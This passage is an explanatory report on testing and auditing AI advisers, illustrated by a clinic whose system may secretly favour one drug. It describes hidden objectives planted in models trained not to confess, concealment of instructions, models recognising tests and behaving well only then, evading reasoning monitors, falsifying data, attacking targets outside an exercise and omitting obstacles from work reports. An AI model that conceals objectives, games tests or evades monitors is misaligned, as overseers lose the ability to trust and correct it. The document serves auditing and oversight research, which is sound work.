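Testing for a bias that is already present requires a different comparison. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) reports on a study in which five leading models overwhelmingly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices would have substantially raised the cost of medicines. Two products with the same ingredient are nearly a matched pair, because there is seldom a medical reason to prefer one. But the comparison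 doesn't reveal the cause of the bias. Famous brands presumably appear more often in training data, which could produce the same bias without anyone intending to serve a particular interest. And because all five models shared the bias, a clinic that checked one against another could have been reassured by their agreement.

### How many responses a test needs

A small test can easily miss a real effect. To compare two recommendation rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent responses needed for each version is approximately

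n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Rates to tell apart | Responses needed per version |
|---|---|
| 35% and 47.6% | 236 |
| 35% and 36% | about 36,000 |

A clinic could easily collect 236 responses per version. But if it found a rate of 35% in both, the true difference could still be almost 9 percentage points in either direction. Detecting a one-point lean takes about 150 times as much data, and a lean that small may still be worth having for a seller, because it would shift 10,000 out of every million prescriptions.

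The formula assumes independent responses, and repeated answers to one case aren't independent. Using the same cases in both versions removes the differences in how often each case leads to A anyway, but the effect of the fee may also vary from case to case. Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 25 points across cases. With 33 cases, the smallest average effect that the test would detect 80% of the time is at least

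2.8 × 25 / √33 ≈ 12 points

where 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. Asking about each case thousands of times would measure the effect on those 33 patients very precisely, but it would hardly improve the estimate for the patients the clinic sees next. With 200 cases, the limit falls to about 5 points. A clinic that can afford 2,000 responses should therefore use many different cases and ask about each one only a few times.

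Testing for many interests makes false alarms more likely. If the clinic tests for 20 interests at a 5% threshold and none of them affects the advice, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the threshold by 20 reduces that chance, but the clinic then needs 449 responses per version instead of 236 to detect the effect in the advertisement study.

Rare steering is harder still to find. If it occurs in one query in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 queries has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing no steered answers. The clinic would need about 3,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, a reviewer would probably mistake a single odd recommendation for an ordinary error.

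### Tests that use a right answer

Some cases have an answer that nobody could dispute. The fund experiment used a dominated option to measure people's mistakes, and a clinic could test its adviser the same way by describing an imaginary treatment that costs more than another, works less often and has all of the same side effects plus one more.

The system might still recommend the worse treatment through ordinary error, so the clinic needs to compare how often it does so with and without a fee attached. If the system recommends the worse treatment 3% of the time when it carries no fee and 12% when it does, ordinary error doesn't explain the difference. Passing this test is much weaker evidence than failing it. In the advertisement study, the models' choices moved among good drugs and not clearly towards bad ones, so the models might have passed while still following the advertisements.

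If the clinic knows the right answer for many past cases, it can look for a pattern in the mistakes. It could use a regression, which estimates how each factor is related to an outcome while holding the others fixed:

chance of wrongly recommending A = a + b × fee + c × serious + d × fee × serious

Here "fee" is 1 if A carries a fee and 0 if not, and "serious" is 1 for a serious case. Suppose the clinic finds these rates of wrongly recommending A:

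| | No fee on A | Fee on A |
|---|---|---|
| Minor cases | 4% | 10% |
| Serious cases | 6% | 36% |

In this example, a is 4 points, b is 6, c is 2 and d is 24. Serious cases are slightly harder in general (c), but mistakes are much more common when a fee is involved (b), especially where the stakes are high (d). A biased adviser that had learned too little about frail patients would produce a large c, with b and d near zero.

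The clinic can separate the effect of the fee from the effect of serious illness only if the fee and the stakes vary independently. The fee-driven adviser that made 100 serious mistakes earned its fee on every serious case and on no minor one, so two of the four combinations of fee and severity would have no cases. Fees also aren't random. If manufacturers pay them mainly on new drugs with little evidence, the system may make more ordinary errors with those drugs. A regression is most useful for deciding where to run a swap test.

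When the system states probabilities, the clinic can check its *calibration*, meaning whether treatments it gives a 70% chance of working do work 70% of the time. Suppose that, among patients for whom the system gives A a 70% chance, A helps 70% when it carries no fee but only 55% when it does. General overconfidence would lower both figures, so the gap suggests that the fee is influencing the system's estimates. The clinic would need outcomes for about 160 patients in each group to detect a gap of this size reliably. It would also have to account for how doctors chose the patients who received A.

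Good calibration doesn't rule out steering, because an adviser can be honest about its probabilities while withholding information. The adviser in the persuasion example could truthfully state a 50% chance of success every time it recommended A and be perfectly calibrated, even though its advice left the clinic no better off.

### Trials with and without the advice

Doctors may ignore bad advice, or follow it only when they already agree with it, so testing the adviser doesn't show what happens to patients. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) developed a trial design that measures the effect on decisions by randomizing, for each case, whether the decision-maker sees the recommendation.

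Outcomes alone don't show how many of the resulting decisions were right. If the doctor gives a patient A, nobody learns how that patient would have done without it, so the clinic can't tell how many patients received A unnecessarily. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that the clinic can still measure how the advice changes that number.

Suppose each group has 1,000 patients and the only choice is whether to give A.

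| | Doctor without advice | Doctor with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Not given A, did well | 600 | 500 |
| Not given A, did badly | 50 | 30 |
| Given A | 350 | 470 |

Because patients were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number who would do well without A. With the advice, 100 fewer of those patients went without A, so 100 more must have received it when they didn't need it. The advice also prevented 20 cases in which a patient went without A and did badly.

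Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the two kinds are equally bad, the advice did harm, with 80 more mistakes overall. If leaving out a needed treatment is more than five times as bad as giving an unnecessary one, the advice helped. The design lets the clinic calculate this break-even point without first agreeing on how bad each kind of mistake is.

An adviser with a fee on A could produce these figures, but so could an honest adviser that puts a high priority on not missing anyone. To find out whether the fee is involved, the clinic would have to compare the effect of the advice in cases with and without the fee.

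The design also assumes that the advice affects patients only through the doctor's decision, and that advice in one case doesn't influence later ones. Steering could easily break the second assumption. If the system persuades a doctor of A's merits on Monday, the doctor may prescribe it on Tuesday without seeing any advice. The two groups would then look more alike than they should, and the trial would understate the harm.

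Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release arrested people on a signature bond or require cash bail. The judges saw a computer-generated recommendation in 948 cases and decided without it in 943. They agreed with it about 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. The recommendations alone did worse than the judges and tended to call for cash bail for people who would not have offended. The judges seldom changed their decisions to match the recommendation, so it could do little good or harm.

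An unchanged error rate can also hide a change in the kind of error. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they answered "yes". People who received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those with no AI. Knowing more about the task made people better at it but did not protect them from the shift.

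Nobody had given this AI an interest, so a shift towards "yes" is not by itself a sign of a misaligned objective. But if "yes" means "prescribe A", a developer who earns money on A would benefit from the shift anyway. The clinic should therefore count unnecessary and missing prescriptions separately rather than rely on a single accuracy figure.

### Consistent recommendations

A system with the wrong objective can still give consistent recommendations, which may incline a doctor to trust it. Economists test for consistency by asking whether a single ranking of the options could explain someone's choices. The basic requirement is that anyone who chooses A when B is available should never choose B when A is available. An adviser that always picks the treatment that pays the highest fee meets this requirement, even though its ranking of treatments is not the doctor's.

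An AI can rank options differently from the doctor even if its recommendations always suit the doctor. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) analyses an AI that may misread the list of options before it chooses the one it ranks highest, so it might overlook an option or recommend one that isn't on the list.

Suppose the doctor prefers A to B and B to C, and the system responds as follows.

| Options the doctor offers | Recommendation |
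|---|---|
| A and B | A |
| A and C | A |
| B and C | B |
| A, B and C | A |
| C only | B |

The doctor has no complaint about any of these answers. The system may rank C last, as the doctor does. Or it may rank C first but never recognise it as an option, perhaps because the manufacturer recently renamed it. The recommendations would be the same in either case until an update added the new name to the system. In the second case, the system might then recommend C to everyone.

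Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI's choices can reveal its whole ranking if it respects the basic relations between lists and never confuses two different lists. The clinic could then compare that ranking with its own. But if the AI always recommends something on the list and may unpredictably overlook any of the other options, its choices reveal nothing about its ranking, because it might have recommended A over B only because it overlooked B. Asking the AI to assess every option before it chooses should reduce this problem, though a steered assessment could still be unfair to B. The theory also assumes that the same list always leads to the same recommendation, which isn't true of most language models.

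People seem to read consistency in advice as a sign of bias. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) studied this in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, using a game with 262 participants. A hidden pot contained either three blue balls and two red, or three red and two blue, and it stayed the same throughout the game. In each round, an adviser drew three balls, returning each one before drawing the next, and then told a guesser which colour was in the majority in the pot. Some advisers earned money when the guesser was right, while others earned money whenever the guesser chose one particular colour.

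In theory, guessers with no information of their own should always follow the advice. When the adviser was human and might be biased, they followed it only about 75% of the time. They followed it less often just after the adviser switched to a different colour, and less often the longer the adviser repeated the same colour. When guessers knew the adviser was unbiased, repetition no longer made them less likely to follow the advice, but a switch still did. Kamijo and colleagues conclude that people take repetition as a sign of bias and revision as a sign of ignorance. People followed a computer adviser more often, and repetition and switching had weaker effects.

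A guesser who reasonably suspects an adviser of bias should still follow the advice. Suppose half of all advisers are honest, a quarter always say "blue" and a quarter always say "red". The honest ones report whichever colour came up most in their latest three draws, as the unbiased human advisers in the experiment did about 90% of the time. After five hints of "blue" in a row, there is an 89% chance that the adviser is biased. The pot is still more likely to be blue than red, by 55% to 45%, because a biased adviser's hints carry no information and an honest adviser's hints are evidence for blue.

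When bias was possible, the guessers followed fewer of the correct hints but still followed many of the wrong ones. This suggests they had trouble telling an honest mistake from manipulation. A doctor who sees the clinic's system recommend A ten times in a row has a similar problem, since those patients may all have needed A. In a swap test, the patients are the same in both versions, so their needs can't explain a difference in the recommendations.

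### When these tests fail

People can test advice for an interest only if they have thought of that interest. They tend to suspect fees and sponsors, but the health advice in *Directional AI Advice* (2026) leans in a way that has no obvious connection to sales. When an AI discussed medication with patients, it usually added warnings, and it recommended antibiotics without reservation only 7.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for diagnostic tests. The paper finds this pattern consistent with the incentives facing AI developers in high-stakes fields, and notes that it need not match the aims of the health system. A missed diagnosis may well bring a developer more blame than an unnecessary scan. A clinic that tested only for the influence of supply contracts would miss this lean.

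This lean also shows how hard it is to judge advice when nobody knows the right answer. Warnings about antibiotics are often sensible, and there is no agreed figure for how often an adviser should recommend a scan. Tests that use dominated options, past mistakes or calibration need some standard of correctness. The main advantage of a swap test is that it doesn't need one, but it shows only that the advice depends on the interest. If the system recommends A 60% of the time with the fee on A and 42% with the fee on B, the right rate could be either of these or neither. A third version that mentions no fee would provide a baseline, though that baseline would include any lean left over from training.

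Steering can also depend on a narrow trigger. Suppose a system favours A only when the case is serious, the doctor seems rushed and the patient has private insurance. If each feature is independently present in one conversation in ten, all three occur together in one conversation in 1,000. Changing one feature at a time in an ordinary case would not trigger the steering. A better test is to list perhaps 20 features that might matter and switch each on in a random half of the test cases. Any particular combination of three then appears in one case in eight, which makes the steering far easier to find if all three features are on the list.

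Finally, a system that recognises a test may give good advice only during the test. Matched cases can look artificial, especially if the doctor's request is unusually tidy or the instructions mention a fee for no apparent reason. The clinic can make its tests harder to recognise by taking real requests from last month, removing the patients' names, and changing only what the swap requires.

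## Examining the model for a hidden objective

Tests that examine only a system's advice can find only the interests that the testers thought to look for. An auditor with access to the model can search more widely for a *hidden objective*, a misaligned objective that the system does not disclose when asked. The auditor may find traces of it in the training data, the model's written reasoning or the activity of its network. A structured search for such objectives is called an *alignment audit*. Developers seldom share training data or weights, so few clinics could carry out an audit themselves, and a clinic mostly depends on audits by developers and outside specialists.

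### What an auditor can examine

The simplest kind of access is more control over conversations. An auditor can run thousands of them, rewrite the system's instructions each time, and have a second AI model write the questions. Some interfaces also allow *prefilling*, where the auditor writes the start of an answer and the model continues it. If the answer has to begin "The real reason to prescribe A is", the rest may mention something that an ordinary reply would leave out. The auditor can also have the model write the user's next message or continue plain text outside a conversation. A model that has learned to keep something out of its replies may still reveal it in these other kinds of writing.

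An auditor may be able to find a hidden objective in the training data before asking the model any questions. The developer of the fee-driven adviser would have records of which answers scored well in training, and these might show that answers recommending A scored higher than equally good answers recommending B. A large model has too much training data for anyone to read in full, but an auditor can have another model rate the examples for suspicious content and then read the worst ones. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that narrow secret loyalties can go undetected when auditors question a model from outside, and that inspecting the training data was better at exposing them.

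Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The doctor may see only the answer. If an auditor reads the steps and finds a mention of the supply contract, the auditor has a lead that might take hundreds of responses to get from a swap test.

The last kind of access is to the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce as it processes text. They can contain information that the output omits. For example, a model that recommends A may have an accurate estimate for B in its activations. There are far too many activations to read directly, but a second network called a *sparse autoencoder* can re-express them as a short list of features, many of which match a topic a person can name. An *activation oracle* is a language model that describes activations in words. Auditors can also alter the activations, for example by adding a pattern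 typical of honest answers, and see how the output changes.

### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether audits can find an objective that was hidden on purpose. They trained a language model to produce whatever reward models score highly, even where those scores are mistaken, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

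The three teams that found the objective could examine the model's weights and training data, while the team that failed could only talk to the model. Lamerton and Roger add in their account of the game that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions, but that sparse autoencoders could recover the objective.

The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams and one model are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because good auditors are scarce and nobody can play again after learning the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent instead of human teams and 56 models instead of one.

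### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models by planting one of 14 hidden behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Some of the models flatter every user, others lean towards Russia's interests when they discuss policy, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from example conversations that display it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods, one more effective than the other. There is one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

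The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged any of the ten guesses correct. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
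| Plain-text continuation, with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations altered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all give the agent a large and varied set of the model's outputs, which the agent rarely managed to collect by itself. None of these tools involves looking inside the network.

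Success rates varied widely between models around the 58.0% average. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned from documents. The four groups are the same size, so its average on the other two must have been about 31%. A model that has learned from documents may reproduce something like them when asked to continue plain text. In the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent do worse.

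The tools for reading or altering activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. They lowered it by almost four points in models given the more effective training against confession, but could still make a large difference in particular cases. One model in the easiest group expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle.

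Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behavior to find, so these success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly flag a sound model. An agent that always makes ten guesses would make ten wrong ones about a sound model. In the clinic, an audit like this would produce suspicions to check with swap tests.

### Why good evidence did not always help

Some tools produced strong evidence that didn't help the agent. The agent never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it without help. When the agent could prefill answers, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

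Other tools misled the agent. Models with activations altered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. When the agent read the Petri summaries, it asked the model about a third as many questions as it did with ordinary chat, and in half of these runs it used the questions to follow up ideas from the summaries. This made it better at detecting some behaviours and worse at detecting others. It caught a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but caught a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60.

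The agent could find the right evidence and still fail to see what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only produced the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were a very good clue, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Similarly, an auditor of the clinic's system could find that features about contracts are active when the model discusses treatment A, and mistake them for a sign that the model had read a lot of hospital paperwork.

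### Planted and natural objectives

Researchers plant an objective so that they know what an audit should find, but a planted objective may be easier to find than one that training produces accidentally. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow extra training changes a small and fairly readable part of what a network represents. An objective that develops over a long reinforcement learning run may be spread more widely, and reading activations could then work less well than it did in AuditBench.

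An accidental objective may also be easier to find than a planted one, because the researchers trained every model not to confess, and an objective that arises by accident may never have had such training. Sycophancy, for example, can do harm without being hidden. The agent reliably found flattery by chatting with the model, because flattery appears in ordinary replies. A lean towards A that appears only in close calls between two good treatments would be much harder to notice, whether or not anyone had planted it.

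Both the investigator and the models it investigated are well behind the best current systems. A stronger investigator would presumably use its tools better, but a stronger model might conceal more. The success rates are therefore more useful for comparing tools than for predicting whether an audit of a new adviser would succeed.

### Written reasoning

A hidden instruction may appear in a model's reasoning even when the model is told not to mention it. In *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models*, Shi, Tifft and Xing (2026) tested this with eight models from five families. They wrote 100 pairs of hidden instructions, each with one harmless instruction, such as always using metric units, and one harmful instruction, such as promoting a fictional investment. Every prompt also told the model not to refer to its instructions.

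A keyword check looked for explicit slips, such as a mention of the system prompt or of the ban. In the three Qwen models, such slips were 6 to 14 percentage points more common when the instruction was harmful. Shi and colleagues then gave only the reasoning to another AI model, which acted as a monitor. For harmful instructions that had passed the keyword check, the monitor named the specific aim 82% of the time. When there was no hidden instruction, its guess still matched the aim in question 12% of the time, presumably because the topic made some guesses easy. On a matched set of cases, the monitor's success rate fell from 81% to 58% when it saw only the final answers.

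This is encouraging, but further tests on some of the models suggest that harm may not be what makes an instruction detectable. The harmful instructions also conflicted with the expert role that the prompt assigned to the model. When Shi and colleagues varied harm and conflict separately, conflict explained detection and harm had no reliable additional effect. An instruction to favour A because of a supply contract hardly conflicts with the role of a medical adviser if A is a reasonable treatment, so it may be harder to detect, as the harmless instructions were. In four of the eight models, the monitor could not distinguish reasoning under a harmless instruction from reasoning under none.

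Shi and colleagues also examined activations in two of the models and found a pattern associated with hiding an instruction. In one of them, adding the pattern made the model conceal instructions it would otherwise have mentioned, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The pattern was nearly the same for harmful and harmless instructions, so an alarm based on it would detect concealment but not whether the hidden instruction was harmful. Many companies have ordinary reasons to keep their instructions confidential.

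All of these instructions were in the prompt. A model might pursue an objective learned in training without any written reasoning, and newer models can do more without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, says that this model can complete many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors. It is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information. In one test, just telling the model that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write much less. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text.

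Telling a misaligned objective from ordinary error is harder without access to the model's reasoning. A monitor that sees only a model's actions can catch something plainly destructive, but OpenAI acknowledges that it can have difficulty distinguishing honest mistakes from subtle, deliberate ones. Outside auditors can't always read the reasoning. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, could read GPT-6 Astra's reasoning but not that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

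A model's activations can also help distinguish a misaligned objective from ordinary error. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. An analysis of the network indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive, so ignorance is a poor explanation for them.

### Comparing explanations with a base model

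Some hidden intentions leave traces too faint for a reader to notice in any one answer. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, looks for them with a *base model*, which has been through pretraining but not post-training. Amram puts a short description of an assistant in front of the same answer, first one description and then another, and compares the probabilities that the base model gives the answer:

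score = log P(answer | description 1) − log P(answer | description 2)

In the main test, a model's instructions gave it a secret desire to harm the user but told it to act helpfully for now. The model answered everyday questions, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed every answer that looked suspicious. The base model then scored the remaining answers twice, once with a description of a secretly harmful assistant and once with a neutral description.

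A single answer is weak evidence. In a related comparison, between secretly harmful and secretly friendly assistants, one answer about a lazy member of a study group scored +0.7, meaning the base model gave it about twice the probability (e^0.7 ≈ 2) under the harmful description as under the friendly one. Adding up the scores of 30 answers works much better. When the harmful model was compared with one that had no secret instruction, the harmful model's answers had the higher total 94% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. When Amram instead asked GPT-4.1 which assistant had written the answers, the equivalent figure was 48%. For the model that had written them, it was 36%, so its judgments tended to be wrong.

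For the clinic, one description could be of an assistant that secretly favours the maker of A, and the other of an impartial assistant. As with a swap test, the auditor would have to think of the first description in advance. A clinic with only one adviser would also need answers from a trusted version of it, to know what score is normal. The method might work on objectives learned in training, since Amram found that a signal remained after a second model was trained on the first one's answers. But the experiments used small models and exaggerated intentions, and nobody yet knows whether a modest commercial bias leaves a trace that a base model can detect.

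### When a model recognises a test

All these methods become less informative if the model behaves differently during an audit. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily cut pollution.

Engineers programmed the cars to cheat, but selection can produce cheating that no one intended. In one experiment that Kovařík and colleagues describe, researchers evolved digital organisms and tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking for it at certain times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the checks and quickly the rest of the time.

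Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant to show how test recognition can make a clean result uninformative. Before testing, there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned. A misaligned assistant writes insecure code in a random 1% of tasks, and an aligned one never does. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the probability that it is misaligned falls to less than 1 in 20,000. But if a misaligned assistant would recognise every test and behave well, the probability stays at 50%.

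The same calculation works for an assistant that recognises only some of the tests.

| Share of tests that a misaligned assistant recognises | Chance that it passes all 1,000 | Probability that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the assistant recognises half of 1,000 tests as tests, the audit loses little value, because the 500 it doesn't recognise are still plenty. If it recognises 90%, the audit loses most of its value. A failed test is still useful evidence however many tests the assistant recognises, because the assistant misbehaved even if it knew it was being tested.

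Auditors can check the model's reasoning for signs that it recognizes a test. OpenAI uses the term *metagaming* for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task, and notes that such reasoning may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues. A count of written mentions therefore gives only a minimum for how often the model reasons this way. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being tested was "not always verbalized".

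### Audits of models released in autumn 2026

Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had the model continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged 34 of the results for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting a user's data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, up from 2.8% for Sol, so Astra might have done better only because it noticed the test more often. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task where either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, although the check can't exclude cases where a model recognised the test but didn't mention it.

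Apollo Research used six invented scenarios and found that Astra recognised tests much more often. The model expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one scenario, it falsified research data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model recognised the tests so often and Apollo had so little time for testing. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, notes that the true rate of recognition may be higher still, because Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models did.

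The gap between 9.6% and Apollo's figures may be partly because OpenAI's test was more realistic, since it started from real conversations. The tasks and settings also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the advice to build swap tests from last month's real requests.

The UK AI Security Institute did find serious misbehaviour when it gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the environment was simulated. This also makes a bad result harder to interpret, because a model that attacks only when it correctly classifies the targets as fake might not attack real ones. The institute had not yet established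 how far this explained Astra's behaviour.

The trend continued in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the main points of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that, without a change of course, people should assume that future versions always know when they are being tested. This is a stronger claim than the published rates of test recognition support, but those rates are minimums, so they can't rule it out.

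In Anthropic's reports, models similarly score well and often recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5, from July, its most aligned model so far on its automated behavioural audit, and later described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression. In June, it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

Most of the OpenAI tests check whether an agent will get around a restriction, delete files or misreport its work. Few resemble the case of a doctor asking which of two good treatments to prescribe. However, both models in the GPT-6.2 release were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and this finding applies directly to advice. If the clinic's system could not open the trial data for B and recommended A without mentioning this, the doctor could not tell that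 the system had never compared the two.

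## How far to rely on an adviser that may be misaligned

Audits and swap tests often leave some doubt about an adviser's objective, so a clinic may have to decide how to use an adviser that is probably sound. If the clinic ignores the adviser, it loses good advice, but if it always obeys, its patients suffer if the adviser turns out to be misaligned. Economists have worked out rules for this situation. Most of these rules limit how much the adviser can change, so the clinic can apply them without knowing the adviser's objective.

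### Discounting extreme reports

In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin assume a known probability that the adviser is aligned, in which case it honestly reports what it believes. Otherwise it may say anything. The doctor also has some evidence that the adviser lacks, and wants the decision rule with the best guaranteed result. To work out that guarantee, the doctor assumes that a misaligned adviser would give the most harmful advice possible.

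The best rule always has a *trust region*, a set of reports that the doctor takes at face value. The doctor treats any report outside the region as if it were the nearest trusted one, meaning the one that would harm the patient least if the doctor acted on it and the actual report were true.

In their medical example, a doctor has to decide whether to order a further test for a patient who is equally likely to be ill or healthy. Testing an ill patient and sparing a healthy one are equally valuable. An AI reads the patient's X-ray and reports a probability of illness. If α is the probability that the AI is aligned, and α is above one half, the lowest trusted report is

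[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the highest is one minus this.

| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None, so the doctor ignores the AI |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose the AI is 75% likely to be aligned and reports a 95% chance of illness, while the doctor's own examination suggests 30%. If the doctor took the report at face value, the combined estimate would be 89%, and the doctor would order the test. Under the rule, the doctor treats the report as 64%, which lowers the combined estimate to 43%, so the doctor doesn't order the test. If the doctor's own estimate is below 36%, no report from this AI can lead to a test, however high the probability it gives.

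The rule targets extreme reports because an honest adviser rarely has near-certain evidence, while a misaligned one can claim certainty whenever that would do the most harm.

The trust region also depends on the stakes. If missing an illness is worse than ordering an unnecessary test, the region moves upwards. The doctor should then trust high reports more and be more sceptical of low, reassuring ones. Dworczak and Smolin recommend that organisations fix such a rule in advance. For example, a clinic could require a second reader or more tests whenever a recommendation falls outside the trust region.

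### When advice is worth having

Suppose a patient has one of ten infections, all equally likely, and each needs a different drug. The right drug scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. An aligned adviser always identifies the infection, while a misaligned one, at worst, is always wrong. A doctor who follows the advice therefore scores, on average, at least the probability that the adviser is aligned. A doctor who ignores the advice and guesses scores 1/10 on average, so following the advice is better if the adviser is more than 10% likely to be aligned. With only two possible infections, guessing scores 1/2 on average, so the threshold is 50%.

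Dworczak and Smolin prove that if any information at all would help with the decision, the threshold lies between one divided by the number of possible states and one half. An adviser that is more likely than not to be aligned is then always worth consulting.

Following an adviser that is 80% likely to be misaligned makes sense in the example only because the doctor has nothing better than a guess and all wrong drugs are equally bad. Suppose one of the ten drugs is dangerous and scores −1 when the patient doesn't need it. A misaligned adviser would recommend it to everyone who doesn't need it, which raises the threshold for following all the advice to a 53% chance that the adviser is aligned. If the doctor refuses to give that drug on the adviser's word but follows the rest of the advice, the threshold is only 11%. The tenth of patients who need the dangerous drug won't get it, but a misaligned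 adviser can no longer use it to do harm.

A doctor with only two options and no evidence beyond the advice has no such middle way. The clinic's 1,000 decisions from earlier show why. A was better by 5 points in 800 cases, while B was better by 50 points in 100 cases and by 5 in another 100. Giving everyone B would lose 4,000 points. An adviser that was wrong every time would lose 9,500. If an aligned adviser is always right, following the advice has a worst-case expected loss of

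(1 − α) × 9,500

This is below 4,000 only if α is above 58%. Below that threshold, the clinic should ignore the adviser completely.

### Limiting discretion and information

A clinic can also limit how many patients a system selects for treatment and what information the system has about them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) analyses both limits. In its model, the system decides whom to treat, which is close to giving advice that doctors routinely follow. The clinic knows how many patients would benefit but not which ones.

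Suppose 30 of 100 patients would benefit from treatment A. Treating one of them scores +1, and treating anyone else scores −1. If the clinic allows only 30 treatments, an aligned system with full information treats those 30. A misaligned system treats 30 of the others. Without the limit, it could treat all 70 patients who would not benefit.

A lower limit reduces the possible gain and the possible loss by the same amount, so each point of possible gain still comes with a point of possible loss. A clinic that gives the worst case more than half the weight in its decision should therefore not use the system at all.

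Restricting the system's inputs can limit the harm a misaligned system does without making an aligned one less useful. Suppose the system sees only the result of a blood test that the clinic doesn't know how to interpret. The test is positive for 12 of the 30 patients who would benefit and for nobody else. Of the other 88 patients, 18 would benefit, or about 20%, but the system can't tell which. An aligned system with 10 treatments to give picks patients who tested positive, and all 10 benefit. A misaligned system picks from the other 88, and about 2 of its 10 patients still benefit.

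| Limits on the system | Score if aligned | Score if misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | +30 | −70 |
| 30 treatments | +30 | −30 |
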